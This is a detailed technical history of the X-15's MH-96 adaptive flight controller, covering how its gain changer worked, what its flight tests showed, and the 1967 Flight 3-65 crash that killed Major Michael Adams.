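# The 1967 X-15 crash and adaptive flight control without stability proofs

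## What were self-adaptive flight controllers meant to do?

A self-adaptive flight controller is an automatic control system that adjusts its own settings in flight, based on what it measures, so that an aircraft responds to its pilot's controls in much the same way at any speed and altitude. The US Air Force paid for the early ones in the second half of the 1950s, when aircraft were starting to fly across ranges of speed and altitude too wide for any single autopilot setting. The best known is the MH-96, also called the adaptive flight control system (AFCS) in NASA's reports, which the Minneapolis-Honeywell Regulator Company built for the third X-15 rocket plane. On 15 November 1967, that aircraft broke up after the MH-96 began oscillating violently, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams.

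Control engineers tend to remember the crash as a warning. In the lecture slides *Adaptive Control*, Åström (2020) lists it among the disasters of a "brave era" in which engineers thought up adaptive schemes, simulated them and flew them without any analysis. Whether it belongs there depends on what the MH-96 was for and how it worked, and explaining both requires some basic facts about feedback.

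### Feedback, gain and lag

Feedback means measuring an error and acting to reduce it. In a simple aircraft damper, a gyroscope measures how fast the aircraft is rolling, the controller multiplies that rate by a number called the gain, and an actuator (the hydraulic ram that moves a control surface) deflects the tail by the resulting amount to oppose the roll. Lawrence Taylor and George Merrick described the X-15's ordinary damper in NASA's *Research-Airplane-Committee Report on Conference on the Progress of the X-15 Project* (1961). Its roll gain was normally 0.3 degrees of tail deflection for each degree per second of roll, so a roll of 10 degrees per second produced 3 degrees of opposing deflection.

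A higher gain corrects errors faster, leaves a smaller remaining error, and makes the aircraft's response depend less on the airframe's characteristics. Delay limits how far a designer can raise it. The electronics, the ram and the aircraft's inertia all delay the response, and in an oscillation this delay appears as phase lag, the fraction of a cycle by which the response trails the command. Once the lag reaches half a cycle, a correction meant to oppose the swing arrives after the swing has reversed and pushes in the same direction. The oscillation still dies away if the disturbance returns around the loop smaller than it started, but grows if it returns larger. The gain at which it returns the same size is called the critical gain, and higher gains are called supercritical.

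One of Åström's examples uses a process made of one integrator (an element that accumulates its input over time) and two identical lags of one second each, with an overall strength *k*. At a frequency of one radian per second, or about six seconds per cycle, the integrator delays the signal by a quarter of a cycle and each lag delays it by an eighth, for a total of half a cycle. The process also multiplies the signal's amplitude by *k*/2 at that frequency. Simple feedback with a controller gain of 1 is therefore stable when *k* is below 2 and unstable when it is above 2. Åström then makes *k* jump from 1 to 5 in the middle of a run, which would make the system unstable under a fixed linear controller with a gain of 1. A cautious designer could have kept the system stable at *k* = 5 by setting the gain below 0.4, but control would have been weak while *k* was 1.

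Bissell's *A History of Automatic Control* describes how engineers recognized during the nineteenth century that feedback systems were prone to instability. Towards the end of that century, Edward Routh in England and Adolf Hurwitz in Switzerland independently derived a test for it. Their test applies to linear equations with constant coefficients, but the coefficients in an aircraft's equations of motion change as it climbs out of the atmosphere.

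Linear equations also predict that an unstable oscillation grows forever, but real hardware has limits, and a component at its limit is in saturation. The actuators that moved the X-15's tail could manage 26 degrees per second. An actuator commanded to move faster than it can falls behind, which is called rate saturation, and this adds lag to a control loop that may already have too much. An oscillation that grows into such limits often settles at a steady size and keeps itself going, which engineers call a limit cycle. Taylor and Merrick saw limit cycles in the X-15 simulator with the ordinary damper, and traced them to rate limiting and to lost motion in the control linkages. When limit cycles also occurred in flight, the pilots did not notice them at first.

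### Why one gain was not enough

Dynamic pressure, ½ρV², where ρ is the air density and V is the speed, determines how strongly a control surface acts. A given tail deflection produces about four times as much force when the speed doubles in the same air, and about a hundredth as much when the aircraft climbs at constant speed to where the air is a hundredth as dense. A change in dynamic pressure corresponds to a change in *k* in Åström's example.

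The third X-15 flew with the MH-96 at dynamic pressures from practically zero to about 1,889 pounds per square foot, or roughly nine tenths of ordinary air pressure at sea level, according to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971). A gain low enough to be safe at the top of that range leaves almost no damping at the bottom. Thompson and Welsh explained in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* that the gain should vary inversely with the effectiveness of the controls to keep the response constant. Annaswamy and Fradkov give the same motive for the whole early field in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021), because constant gains may confine an aircraft to a small range of speeds and altitudes.

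The other two X-15s flew well throughout with a conventional damper whose gains the pilot selected from the cockpit. Thompson and Welsh compared pilots' ratings of this damper and the adaptive MH-96 across the phases of flight and found little difference wherever the air was reasonably thick. One reason they gave was that both systems felt completely damped to the pilot. The damping ratio, a measure of how quickly an oscillation dies out, stayed above 0.3 with the conventional damper and at a constant 0.5 with the MH-96.

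The exception was thin air, above all during re-entry. The MH-96, with its higher gain, usually removed the aircraft's wobbles before the deceleration built up. The conventional damper usually did not, and the pilot could hardly do so by hand, because the frequency of the wobble kept changing as dynamic pressure rose and a badly timed correction made it worse. The practical case for a self-adjusting gain was therefore strongest for flights out of the atmosphere and back, and for vehicles not yet flown.

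### What gain scheduling would have required

Most supersonic aircraft in service already changed their autopilot gains in flight by gain scheduling. Instruments measured air data such as speed and pressure, and the autopilot used the gain that the designers had worked out beforehand for those conditions. Lieutenant Gregory of the Air Force described the drawbacks of this method in *Self-Adaptive Flight-Control Studies Applicable to Dyna-Soar*. Designers needed accurate figures for the aircraft's stability over its entire range of flight, and the aircraft had to be able to measure air data throughout that range. Working out the adjustments took a long time, and flight tests had to confirm them. Any later change to the airframe, such as a bigger tail fin, meant more adjusting and testing.

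Air data was of limited use on the X-15. Its pilots used the pressure-derived readings of airspeed and altitude only below Mach 2 and 80,000 feet, but the aircraft flew above 350,000 feet. Beyond those limits, an inertial platform supplied speed and height, but it measured the aircraft's motion and could not measure the surrounding air.

Ballistic missiles avoided the problem by changing their gains at preset times, since their flight path was known in advance. That would not work for the vehicle Gregory had in mind, Dyna-Soar, a winged glider that the Air Force meant to boost to near-orbital speed on a rocket. Its flight path could vary, it would pass through regions with no usable air data, its structure might change unpredictably under aerodynamic heating, and it had to perform on its first flight. Gregory also objected to scheduling in principle, because only flight testing guarantees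 that the scheduled gain matches the vehicle's stability. The controller itself cannot detect errors in the figures used to make the schedule.

### The Air Force programme

The remedy was to add a second feedback loop that adjusted the gain. In 1956 the Air Research and Development Command, the branch of the Air Force responsible for new technology, began a programme to find ways of adjusting autopilots by measuring their performance directly, without air data. The Air Force defined a system as self-adaptive if it could change its parameters through "an internal process of measurement, evaluation, and adjustment" to suit a changing environment. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe many other definitions from these years, which differed over what adapted and to what.

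Studies in 1956 persuaded the Air Force that such a system was feasible in theory. Contracts in 1957 to find out whether it was practical led to trials on two jet fighters, the F-94 and the F-101. Air Force pilots rated Honeywell's system on the F-101 excellent. It gave them a constant response in all flight conditions, and they could not feel the small oscillation it used to set its gain.

Researchers working on self-adaptive flight control met at the Wright Air Development Center in Ohio on 13 and 14 January 1959. The 470-page *Proceedings Of The Self Adaptive Flight Control Systems Symposium* (Gregory, 1959) includes papers from Honeywell, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), General Electric and the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, among others. The papers varied widely, and much of what they described had already flown. Proofs of stability for adaptive controllers came later,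 mostly in the 1970s and around 1980 by Åström's chronology.

Besides even handling, the sponsors wanted an autopilot that took little of the pilot's time, because a Dyna-Soar pilot would have to navigate, manage the vehicle's energy and carry out a military mission. Gregory also expected the controllers to improve reliability. A loop that raises its own gain when the controls grow weak in thin air will also do so when a component deteriorates, and if one of several parallel channels went dead, the others could make up for it. The F-101 recordings gave this some support by showing the gain rise to compensate for failing parts. Gregory did not discuss the drawback that a pilot who feels no change in the aircraft may not learn that something has failed.

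### The X-15 as a test

By 1958 the government was satisfied that adaptive control was practical, but showing what it could do required a wider range of flight conditions than the fighters could cover. The X-15 could cover that range. North American Aviation built three of these single-seat rocket planes to study flight at hypersonic speeds and extreme altitudes, and they made 199 flights between June 1959 and October 1968. Dana (1992), who flew the last of those flights, describes a typical one in *The X-15 Airplane*. A B-52 bomber carried the X-15 to 45,000 feet and released it at Mach 0.8. The rocket engine burned for about 85 seconds, after which the aircraft coasted up to perhaps 250,000 feet, fell back into the atmosphere and glided to a dry lake bed at Edwards, California. Free flight lasted about 12 minutes on average. Near the top, where the air was too thin for the tail surfaces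 to work, small rockets in the nose and wings turned the aircraft.

Before committing itself, the Air Force wanted to know whether success on the X-15 would carry over to Dyna-Soar. Gregory reported a comparison of the two during re-entry, with the X-15 descending from a flight that peaked at 6,400 feet per second and 290,000 feet, and a typical Dyna-Soar from 24,000 feet per second at 250,000 feet. Although the X-15 was much slower, its dynamic pressure and the natural damping of its pitching motion varied more in total and changed far more quickly. A controller that could keep up with the X-15 should therefore be able to handle Dyna-Soar. This reasoning was sound for rates of change, but it did not address the linkages and actuators of either vehicle.

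Honeywell's contract for the X-15 system dates from June 1959. Dennis Jenkins, in his history of the X-15 for NASA, describes the result as a control system intended for Dyna-Soar, while Gregory's account from the time describes the X-15 work as a separate programme that would benefit Dyna-Soar. An engine explosion on the ground wrecked the third X-15 before it had flown, and North American rebuilt it with the adaptive system in place of the simple damper. Gregory gives May 1961 as the planned start of flight tests, but the first flight took place on 20 December. The MH-96 flew 65 times.

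### Two ways of adapting

The 1959 symposium included two quite different kinds of adaptive controller, which later accounts often confuse. Honeywell's approach was to keep the gain as high as possible. H. Schuck of Honeywell explained the reasoning at the symposium, in a passage that Åström reproduces. The pilot's command goes to a reference model, a simple system that responds as the designers would like the aircraft to respond, and the difference between the model's response and the aircraft's drives the control surface. If the gain is high enough, the aircraft will follow the model almost regardless of how effective its controls are. An ordinary linear loop becomes unstable long before the gain is that high, so Honeywell built a nonlinear loop and let it operate at the edge of oscillation. In the MH-96, a device called the gain changer kept the loop there by raising or lowering the gain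 according to the size of a small oscillation in the loop.

The 1958 method of Philip Whitaker's MIT group, now known as the MIT rule, also compares the aircraft with a reference model, but it uses the error to adjust the controller's parameters rather than searching for the edge of oscillation. It changes each parameter in the direction that reduces the squared error, a form of gradient descent.

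The MH-96 did not use the MIT rule, though the two designs are easy to confuse. Both had a reference model and computed an error signal from it, and both are linked to the F-101, since Honeywell tested its system on that type and Åström lists the F-101A as the aircraft for MIT's. In the MH-96, however, the model error moved the tail, and the gain depended only on the oscillation. Mathematical results about the MIT rule therefore do not carry over to the MH-96, whose safety depended on whether the size of a small oscillation reliably showed how close the loop was to instability.

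## How did the X-15's MH-96 controller adjust itself?

### From the stick to the tail

The MH-96 was a rate-command system, in which the position of the stick set how fast the aircraft should rotate and the controller moved the tail until the aircraft reached that rate. When the pilot pushed the stick sideways, it sent an electrical signal proportional to the movement to the reference model for roll. This model was a first-order lag, the simplest model that responds gradually. NASA gave the time constant as a third of a second in roll and half a second in pitch. If the pilot abruptly commanded a roll of 30 degrees per second, the model's output reached 19 degrees per second after a third of a second and 28.5 after a full second.

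A gyroscope measured the actual roll rate, and the controller subtracted it from the model's output. If the model's output was 19 degrees per second and the aircraft was rolling at 15, the error was 4 degrees per second. The error passed through a network that advanced its phase, to offset some of the lag elsewhere in the loop, and through a variable-gain amplifier. At a gain of 0.3, this error became a command for 1.2 degrees of tail deflection. A servo turned that command into movement of the control linkage, which worked the hydraulic actuators that moved the tail surfaces. The left and right halves of the horizontal tail moved in opposite directions for roll and together for pitch.

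Honeywell designed this loop to respond to signals varying three to five times as fast as the model could follow, so that the aircraft would track the model closely. Yaw was the exception, because the pilot sent no electrical command to that axis. Dydek (2007) set the desired yaw rate to zero when reconstructing the MH-96 for simulation in *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System*.

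Honeywell's equipment, which weighed less than 110 pounds, supplemented the mechanical controls. The cables and rods from the stick still moved the tail directly, so the pilot could fly the aircraft as before with the electronics off. The servo could add about 15 degrees of surface movement on either side of a trim position, and a slower loop shifted the trim position when the controller needed more. However, the pilot could demand more movement through the linkage than the electronics could handle.

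### The gain changer

Designers of conventional autopilots leave a gap, called the gain margin, between the gain and its critical value. Honeywell gave up nearly all of that margin, so the MH-96 had to continuously locate the critical gain in flight from the small oscillation in the loop.

Gregory described how Honeywell made that oscillation identifiable by its frequency. A filter and the phase-advancing network ensured that, as the gain rose, the hydraulic servo would start to oscillate before anything else in the loop, and at a known frequency. On the F-101 fighter, this was 4 cycles per second. On the X-15, the designers placed it above the frequency at which the aircraft naturally wobbled and below the lowest frequency at which its structure vibrated. In principle, only the gain reaching its critical value could then cause an oscillation at that frequency.

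Thompson and Welsh describe how the gain changer measured the oscillation. A band-pass filter passed only the part of the servo signal near the chosen frequency. A rectifier turned this alternating signal into a steady voltage proportional to the size of the oscillation. A circuit compared this voltage with a fixed reference, and the difference drove a motor that lowered the gain if the oscillation was too large and raised it if too small. When there was no oscillation, the reference voltage slowly drove the gain up until one appeared.

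In simplified notation, with *K* for the gain, *A* for the measured size of the oscillation and *A*₀ for the set level, the rule is

d*K*/d*t* = *c*(*A*₀ − *A*),

where *c* is a positive constant. Dydek added limits to a rule of this kind. The gain had to stay between a minimum and a maximum, and it could fall quickly but rise only slowly, so that it escaped instability fast and then crept back towards the critical value. The reconstruction is a better guide to the logic than to the hardware's tuning. Its band-pass filter is centred on half a cycle per second, an eighth of the frequency recorded on the F-101, and it leaves out a filter against structural vibration that gave the designers a good deal of trouble.

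The MH-96 also used the gain to control when the aircraft's small control rockets operated. In very thin air no oscillation could build up, so the gain climbed to its maximum. A high gain therefore indicated that the aircraft needed the rockets, and the MH-96 switched them on automatically when the average gain passed the 90 per cent level and off when it fell below 60 per cent. According to Holleman (1966), *Summary of High-Altitude and Entry Flight Control Experience with the X-15 Airplane*, the rockets became stronger than the tail at a dynamic pressure of 10 pounds per square foot.

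### A tenfold change during re-entry

If the delays in the loop stay the same, the critical gain is inversely proportional to the tail's effectiveness. Suppose that early in re-entry the critical gain is 0.5 degrees of tail for each degree per second of error, and the controller is operating at that gain. When thicker air makes the tail ten times as effective, the critical gain falls to 0.05. A controller still at 0.5 would then have ten times the critical gain, and would have to lower its gain to 0.05 to be as close to instability as it was at the start.

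The gain changer could react only after an oscillation had appeared, so it always lowered the gain a little late. We can calculate the effect of this lag for a simplified loop in which tail deflection accumulates into roll rate and everything else amounts to a pure delay of a sixteenth of a second. At its critical gain, this loop oscillates at 4 cycles per second, the F-101's figure. If the effectiveness of the tail rises tenfold over 20 seconds at a steady percentage rate, and the gain follows three seconds behind, the effectiveness grows by a factor of 10^(3/20), or 1.41, during the lag. The gain therefore stays 41 per cent above critical throughout.

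At that excess, each cycle of the oscillation is about two and a half times as large as the one before. A tail movement of a tenth of a degree grows to nearly a full degree in a little over half a second. By then, the tail would have to move faster than its limit of 26 degrees per second to keep up, so rate saturation would set in.

The delay on the X-15 was also unpredictable because the control linkages had slack, known as lost motion or hysteresis. The servo could move slightly in either direction without moving the tail. The slack absorbed small oscillations, so the aircraft did not respond and the feedback loop was in effect open. NASA found that during re-entry the tail could become effective enough to make the loop unstable at maximum gain, yet no oscillation would appear. The loop closed only when a disturbance was large enough to take up the slack, and by then the gain might be several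 times too high.

### What the designers did before flight

Honeywell analysed the MH-96 before it flew, so Åström's picture of adaptive schemes flown without any analysis describes it poorly. The company's 361-page preliminary study, *Advanced Flight Vehicle Self-Adaptive Flight Control System. Part I. Study* (Boskovich, Cole and Mellen, 1960), appeared more than a year before the first flight, and a volume on the design followed in February 1961. The proceedings of the 1959 symposium, edited by Gregory, include a 23-page paper on analysing an adaptive flight controller with a bi-stable element, a component that switches between two states. Honeywell also used analog computers and could draw on the F-101 trials.

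The engineers then connected a laboratory version of the MH-96 to the X-15 simulator, a full-size working copy of the aircraft's control system with a cockpit, sticks, cables, linkages, servos and hydraulic actuators. An analog computer calculated the aircraft's motion in all six degrees of freedom, so pilots could fly whole missions from launch to landing. The simulator exposed several faults that neither the calculations nor the F-101 had shown, but it did not prove that the gain changer would keep the loop stable under every condition.

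The first problem was lost motion in the X-15's linkages, which had much more of it than the F-101's. When the gain drifted too high and a disturbance closed the loop, the servos moved too fast for the tail actuators to follow, and the linkage passed the excess movement back to the pilot's stick, making it shake. The engineers put flow restrictors in the servos to bring their top speed closer to the tail actuators'. They also made the gain changer cut the gain quickly, before the shaking grew large enough for the pilot to notice.

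Sharp stick movements caused the opposite error. They contained enough oscillation to drive the gain down, and at high altitude a dip in the gain could briefly switch off the control rockets when the pilot needed them. The engineers added a filter and a limiter to reduce the effect of large, slow stick inputs on the gain changer, and changed the switching logic to tolerate brief dips.

A more awkward fault appeared shortly before the MH-96 was due to fly, when the horizontal tail began to resonate on a flight with the ordinary damper. The gyroscope had picked up vibration in the structure, the damper responded by moving the tail, and that movement added to the vibration. The MH-96's gains were much larger, so it would need a very deep notch filter, a circuit that suppresses a narrow band of frequencies. A notch filter also delays signals at the lower frequencies that the controller needs,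 and this one added enough phase lag to produce limit cycles. In the simplified loop above, increasing the delay by half lowers the critical gain by a third.

No setting of the filter cured both problems. A deeper notch gave more protection against structural resonance but added lag and worsened the limit cycles. The engineers chose a shallower notch and compensated by lowering both the maximum and the minimum gain. According to NASA's account, they found no acceptable compromise until they did this. It gave up some of the high gain in thin air that was the reason for having an adaptive system.

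The tail still had a rate limit. On the simulator, the aircraft followed the model closely when the pilot commanded a small step in roll. After a large step, the tail moved at its maximum speed and still fell behind, the roll clearly deviated from the model, and the aircraft swung sideways. Large pitch commands could be worse because the same two surfaces controlled pitch and roll. A pitch command that used all their available speed left none for roll control or damping.

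### What 65 flights showed

The first seven flights of the MH-96 were acceptance tests. Honeywell had corrected every known fault before the fifth flight, and the system met its specifications. Nine pilots then flew it on 58 more flights, reaching altitudes up to 354,200 feet.

NASA found that during those flights the gain drifted above and below the critical value predicted by the theory and, most of the time, was not close to it. Turbulence, electrical noise, structural vibration and the pilot's own movements all contain some oscillation at the frequency that the band-pass filter passed. The gain changer could not distinguish this oscillation from the approach of instability, so it lowered the gain unnecessarily. This was usually harmless. Thompson and Welsh judged the handling acceptable even at minimum gain, and the pilots seldom noticed the difference. On one flight, however, electrical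 noise lowered the gain so far that the pilot stopped using the automatic blending of rockets and tail and fired the rockets by hand.

The flights also tested the claim that an adaptive controller needs little prior knowledge of the airframe. Honeywell had included two extra loops because the X-15 tended to become unstable in roll at high angles of attack when it carried its lower tail fin. In 1962 NASA decided to fly without the fin. The simulator showed that the loops would then make a combined rolling and yawing oscillation less stable, so the engineers removed them. NASA took this as evidence that the system was sensitive to changes in the aircraft. The engineers later reconnected one of the loops for several flights and measured no effect on stability, which was evidence against that sensitivity.

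Other changes made no difference to the handling. Engineers added and removed pods at the wing tips, fitted a distorted tail panel, and coated one side of the tail with half an inch of heat-shielding material. On the simulator, they changed the aircraft's aerodynamic properties enough to make it uncontrollable without assistance, and pilots still rated it acceptable with the MH-96. Those ratings applied when the gain was near critical, so they are a weaker guide to typical flights.

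In *Control Experiences of the X-15 Pertinent to Lifting Entry* (1965), Holleman reported that pilots rated every version of the X-15's controls satisfactory for re-entry and the MH-96's rate-command controls the best. He compared a re-entry using the MH-96, the most sophisticated system, with one using the least sophisticated, and found smaller sideways swings with the MH-96, although different pilots flew the two re-entries. In NASA's report, a pilot called the adaptive aircraft "vastly superior" above the atmosphere and during re-entry, mainly because it left him free to attend to other things.

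Only some of this advantage came from adaptation. For flight outside the atmosphere, the same assessment credited the automatic attitude hold, the rate-command stick and the good side-mounted controller. For re-entry, it credited the high-gain damping, which did depend on the gain changer, and the use of a single stick to control both rockets and tail. Thompson and Welsh pointed out that a fixed-gain system could also have rate command and hold modes, and could switch between several fixed gains if one was not enough. They doubted that the aircraft then in service with adaptive controllers needed them.

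Rate command also had drawbacks. A conventional aircraft lowers its nose as it slows, so the pilot has to pull back steadily on the stick to land. The MH-96 held the nose where it was, so the pilot had to push forward abruptly at the end of the flare, the manoeuvre that levels the aircraft before touchdown. Some pilots trimmed the nose down beforehand to make the landing feel more normal. The system also removed the usual changes in stick force and response, so the aircraft felt solid until the pilot lost control. Pilots who had come to trust the system sometimes stopped trusting it after it surprised them.

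The electronics proved dependable. Most of the system was duplicated. Fixed-gain channels ran alongside the adaptive ones as a further safeguard and set the lowest gain the system could reach. In 65 flights, two lasting failures affected performance, and the pilot noticed only one of them. On the ground, technicians found eight other failed components.

NASA used reliability models to estimate a mean time between failures of 200 hours for the MH-96 and 100 hours for the fixed-gain system. The MH-96's servos, which had no duplicates, limited its figure; the estimate for the electronics alone was 100,000 hours. At the design stage, Gregory had forecast 925 hours for the basic pitch channel. The 65 flights, at about 12 minutes each, gave only 13 hours of free flight, too little to confirm any of these numbers. Two failures in 13 hours would count against the 200-hour estimate if faults of that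 size met the models' definition of failure. Reliability models of this kind cover only broken parts, so they did not account for the MH-96's most dangerous behaviour, which occurred with every part working.

### Two flights without roll control

The third X-15 briefly became uncontrollable in roll on two flights before the fatal one. Holleman wrote that the designers recognized early on that the tail actuators could not follow very fast commands, and that this would cause kicks in the stick and instability. But they did not expect the problem to occur in flight, so they did not change the aircraft's hardware. For nearly 40 flights it did not occur, even during re-entries from the highest altitudes.

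The first incident occurred on a fairly routine flight, when the pilot made a modest pitch command together with some roll. The servo reached its maximum speed and began to lag, which weakened the pitch damping and made the roll loop unstable. The pitch and roll rates both exceeded the recorder's range, and the trace of the servo's position became a sawtooth of straight lines because the servo was moving back and forth at its top speed. Control returned once the commands and gains decreased.

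A modest command had such an effect because the pitch gain was at its maximum, far above the critical value for that flight condition. At that gain, even a small error calls for a large, rapid movement. NASA traced the excess gain in both incidents to a false reading in the gain changer, this time in the dangerous direction. The amplifier clipped its output at fixed limits, so a large, steady signal held the output at one limit and erased any small oscillation on top of it. The filter then had no signal in its frequency band to pass on, and the gain changer raised the gain as it would have in calm flight.

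Turbulence and noise had pushed the gain down, and the fixed-gain channels provided a lower limit. Saturation pushed the gain up, and the only upper limit was the system's maximum gain, which was meant for air so thin that the tail hardly worked. Once the gain exceeded the critical value, the loop began to oscillate. The oscillation grew until the actuators reached their rate limits, and then it sustained itself. The gain changer now had an oscillation to detect, but the large signals that had hidden the small oscillation could continue to mask this one.

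The way Honeywell had connected the MH-96 to the aircraft made the system easier to saturate. Since the pilot could also move the tail through the mechanical linkage, the electronic system's built-in limits did not restrict his commands, and a large stick movement saturated the electronics immediately. Thompson and Welsh considered a purely electrical stick the obvious solution, though not always a practical one. Because the same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, the problem then spread from pitch to roll.

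Holleman put more weight on the lag from rate limiting than on the gain. The two explanations are compatible, since the excess gain drove the servo to its limit and the resulting lag made the loop even less stable, but they suggest different repairs. Holleman proposed a simple circuit in the servo loop to reduce the lag at the low frequencies where it was harmful. In simulation, the circuit appeared likely to improve control with little loss of performance elsewhere. The simulator had not helped predict the incident, however. It could not reproduce the instability until the engineers raised the capacity and pressure of its hydraulic system to match the aircraft's.

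The third X-15 probably never received the new circuit. NASA recorded only one functional change to the MH-96 in the whole programme, the removal of the two extra loops before the tenth flight. The instability in pitch returned on the aircraft's last flight, just after it came out of a spin.

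## What happened on Flight 3-65?

### The plan

Flight 3-65 was the 65th flight of the third X-15, and it was meant to be routine. E. J. Adkins of the X-15 Research Projects Office approved the flight plan for 31 October 1967. The *X-15 Flight Request* set a peak altitude of 250,000 feet and a landing about ten minutes after launch. The engine would shut down after 78 seconds. Adams would then rock the wings 10 degrees to each side, at less than 5 degrees per second, so that a camera could sweep the horizon. He would hold pitch, roll and heading to within 2 degrees from peak altitude until he was ready to re-enter.

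The engine failed to start properly on 31 October, so the flight took place on 15 November with the same experiments. Capasso's *X-15 Operations Flight Report* (1967) reports that technicians had got a "traversing probe" working in the pod on the right wing tip. The motor that moved this probe to measure the shock wave ahead of the pod had never run on a high-altitude flight. Adams was making his seventh X-15 flight. He had practised this mission for 23 hours in the simulator, according to Jenkins's history for NASA (2015).

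### The electrical disturbance

Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstructed the flight to the second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. The B-52 released Adams at 10:30:07, at 45,000 feet, with everything working. At 10:31:07, as he climbed through about 90,000 feet, the probe's motor drive began to arc. Air insulates less well as it thins, so equipment that works on the ground can spark at altitude. The arcing disturbed the aircraft's electrical system until 10:33:53, and noise appeared in every channel of data the aircraft was sending to the ground.

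Jenkins explains that the disturbance also made the MH-96 respond as if the air were thicker than it was, so it failed to switch on the control rockets. This fits the MH-96's design, in which noise could lower the gain and a low gain kept the rockets off. Barshi and colleagues concluded that Adams had no reliable control while the disturbance lasted.

At 10:31:28, just after the planned time for engine shutdown, Adams reported two warning lights, which indicated faults in the inertial flight data system, whose platform and computer supplied his attitude, speed and height. The aircraft had no reliable backup for this information at high altitude. Six seconds later, with the lights still on, he followed the normal plan and switched his main instrument to its precision mode. He also changed the source of several readings, including height and speed, to the inertial system.

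### The drift and the misread needle

Adams rocked the wings from 10:31:40 to 10:32:00, and rolled two or three times as far as the plan allowed. Jenkins attributes this to a misread instrument. Barshi and colleagues emphasize the rockets, which were working only intermittently. With almost no air to slow it, a roll continues until something stops it, so a rocket that fired late could have let the wings swing too far. During this manoeuvre the nose began to drift slowly to the right. Barshi and colleagues suggest that the effort of rocking the wings precisely with unreliable rockets may have kept Adams from noticing the drift.

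At 10:32:28 he reported that he had lost the MH-96's pitch and roll dampers. He reset them and continued. Jenkins places this failure earlier, at the start of the arcing, but Capasso's report puts it after the computer warning, which agrees with the later time. Resetting a damper and continuing had worked on the same aircraft in August 1965, when the yaw damper failed three times in the first 32 seconds of a flight. The pilot, Joe Engle, reset it each time, flew to 271,000 feet and landed safely.

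The flight controller told Adams at 10:32:51 that he was over the top at about 261,000 feet. The planned peak was 250,000 feet. The usual figure for the actual peak is 266,000 feet, which appears in NASA's *X-15 Ship #3 Launched over Delamar Lake, NV* and matches the 81.1 kilometres in Spacefacts' *X-15 flights*. The difference between 261,000 and 266,000 feet mattered for Adams's record because the Air Force counted a flight above 50 miles, or 264,000 feet, as a space flight. It awarded him astronaut wings after his death.

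By then the nose was pointing 15 degrees to the right of the flight path. The drift paused and then resumed. At 10:33:05 Adams took over the control rockets with the manual stick on his left, while still trying to hold the precise attitude the experiments required. He was supposed to disengage the MH-96 when he did this, but he left it on. Barshi and colleagues believe he forgot to disengage it.

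The manual rockets could have corrected the drift, but the pilot's main instrument, the attitude indicator, made it easy to turn the wrong way. Its vertical needle showed sideslip, the angle between the nose and the direction of travel, in the normal mode, but a small error in attitude in the precision mode. NASA's 1971 report on the MH-96 describes heading error as the usual choice at high altitude, but according to Jenkins the needle showed bank error on this flight.

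A pilot who mistakes a bank error for sideslip will fire the yaw rockets to centre the needle. Turning the nose does not level the wings, so the needle stays off centre and he keeps turning the nose. Jenkins says that Adams made this mistake once he was on the manual stick. Barshi and colleagues say only that his inputs were consistent with reading the needle as if it were in its normal mode. Within about 30 seconds of the drift resuming, the aircraft was flying sideways.

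### Spin, recovery and break-up

At 10:33:39, Adams radioed that the aircraft seemed "squirrelly". He reported a spin at 10:34:01 and again at 10:34:16 and 10:34:19. No pilot had spun an X-15 at such speeds before, and the engineers had no recovery procedure to give him.

Accounts differ on the altitude at which the spin began. Jenkins gives 130,000 feet, while *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) gives 230,000 feet and a speed near Mach 5. The timing of the radio calls supports the higher figure. Adams made his "squirrelly" call 48 seconds after the controller told him that he was over the top, and an object falling freely from 266,000 feet drops about 36,000 feet in that time. Falling to 130,000 feet would have taken about a minute and a half, but Adams first reported a spin about 20 seconds sooner.

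Adams used both the tail surfaces and the rockets to counter the spin. After three turns, at 10:34:30, the aircraft came out of the spin at about 118,000 feet, upside down and diving at roughly 45 degrees. According to NASA's *Michael J. Adams*, the pilot still had a good chance of rolling upright, pulling out of the dive and landing.

Seven seconds later, at 10:34:37, the MH-96 entered a limit cycle. It drove the tail surfaces back and forth between their limits at top speed, and the aircraft pitched more and more violently as it fell at 160,000 feet per minute into thickening air. The loads passed 15 g vertically, in both directions, and 8 g sideways. At 10:34:54, the aircraft began to break up at about 62,000 feet, northeast of Johannesburg, California. Orr and colleagues write that the accelerations incapacitated Adams, who died either in the break-up or when the wreckage hit the ground.

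The flight lasted 4 minutes and 47 seconds from launch to break-up. NASA's biography of Adams says 10 minutes and 35 seconds, and several popular accounts repeat a time of about ten minutes. The longer figure may be a clock time of 10:35 misread as a duration, since the same biography puts him at the top of the climb at 10:33 and in a spin at 10:34. Spacefacts gives 4 minutes 51.4 seconds, which agrees with 10:34:58, when Barshi and colleagues say the largest pieces hit the ground. But the wreckage could not have fallen 62,000 feet in the four seconds after break-up, so that time more likely marks the end of the tracking data.

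### What the control room knew

Pete Knight, another X-15 pilot, was Adams's flight controller. At 10:32:43 he told Adams that he was right on the heading, and at 10:33:01 he said that Adams's heading was going in the right direction. At 10:33:25, as the aircraft turned towards a right angle to its flight path, Knight said that it was a little high but in "real good shape".

The control room had no display of heading. Radar showed the controllers the aircraft's path, which was close to the plan, but in near-vacuum an aircraft can follow the right path while pointing in any direction. Readings from the nose sensor that measured angle of attack and sideslip did drift, but Jenkins notes that everybody knew the sensor was unreliable above 250,000 feet. Two seconds after Adams first reported a spin, the control room asked him to retract an experiment and turn on a camera. At least one person in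 the room thought he might be exaggerating.

The controllers had other signs of trouble. Barshi and colleagues list the sudden noise in the data, a mismatch between the height and speed reported by the aircraft and those measured by radar, and the warning lights. During the wing rocking, one member of the ground team saw unusually large movements of the pitch and roll servos and told Knight that Adams had a control problem. Adams then reported that he had lost the dampers. None of the key transmissions that Barshi and colleagues reproduce includes a warning to Adams.

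The rules in the flight request help explain why. While the X-15 was still under the B-52's wing, a fault in the telemetry, the flight control system or the inertial platform would have been enough to cancel the launch. If the inertial system failed after the drop, the pilot was to proceed as planned and switch the needles back to showing angle of attack and sideslip. If a damper failed after engine shutdown, he was to re-enter at an angle of attack of 15 degrees instead of 20.

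Adams later read the vertical needle as sideslip. It would have been showing sideslip if he had followed the rule for an inertial failure. The reading would have been doubtful near the top of the flight, where the nose sensor worked poorly, but more useful on the way down. Knight acknowledged the warning lights but did not remind Adams of the rule.

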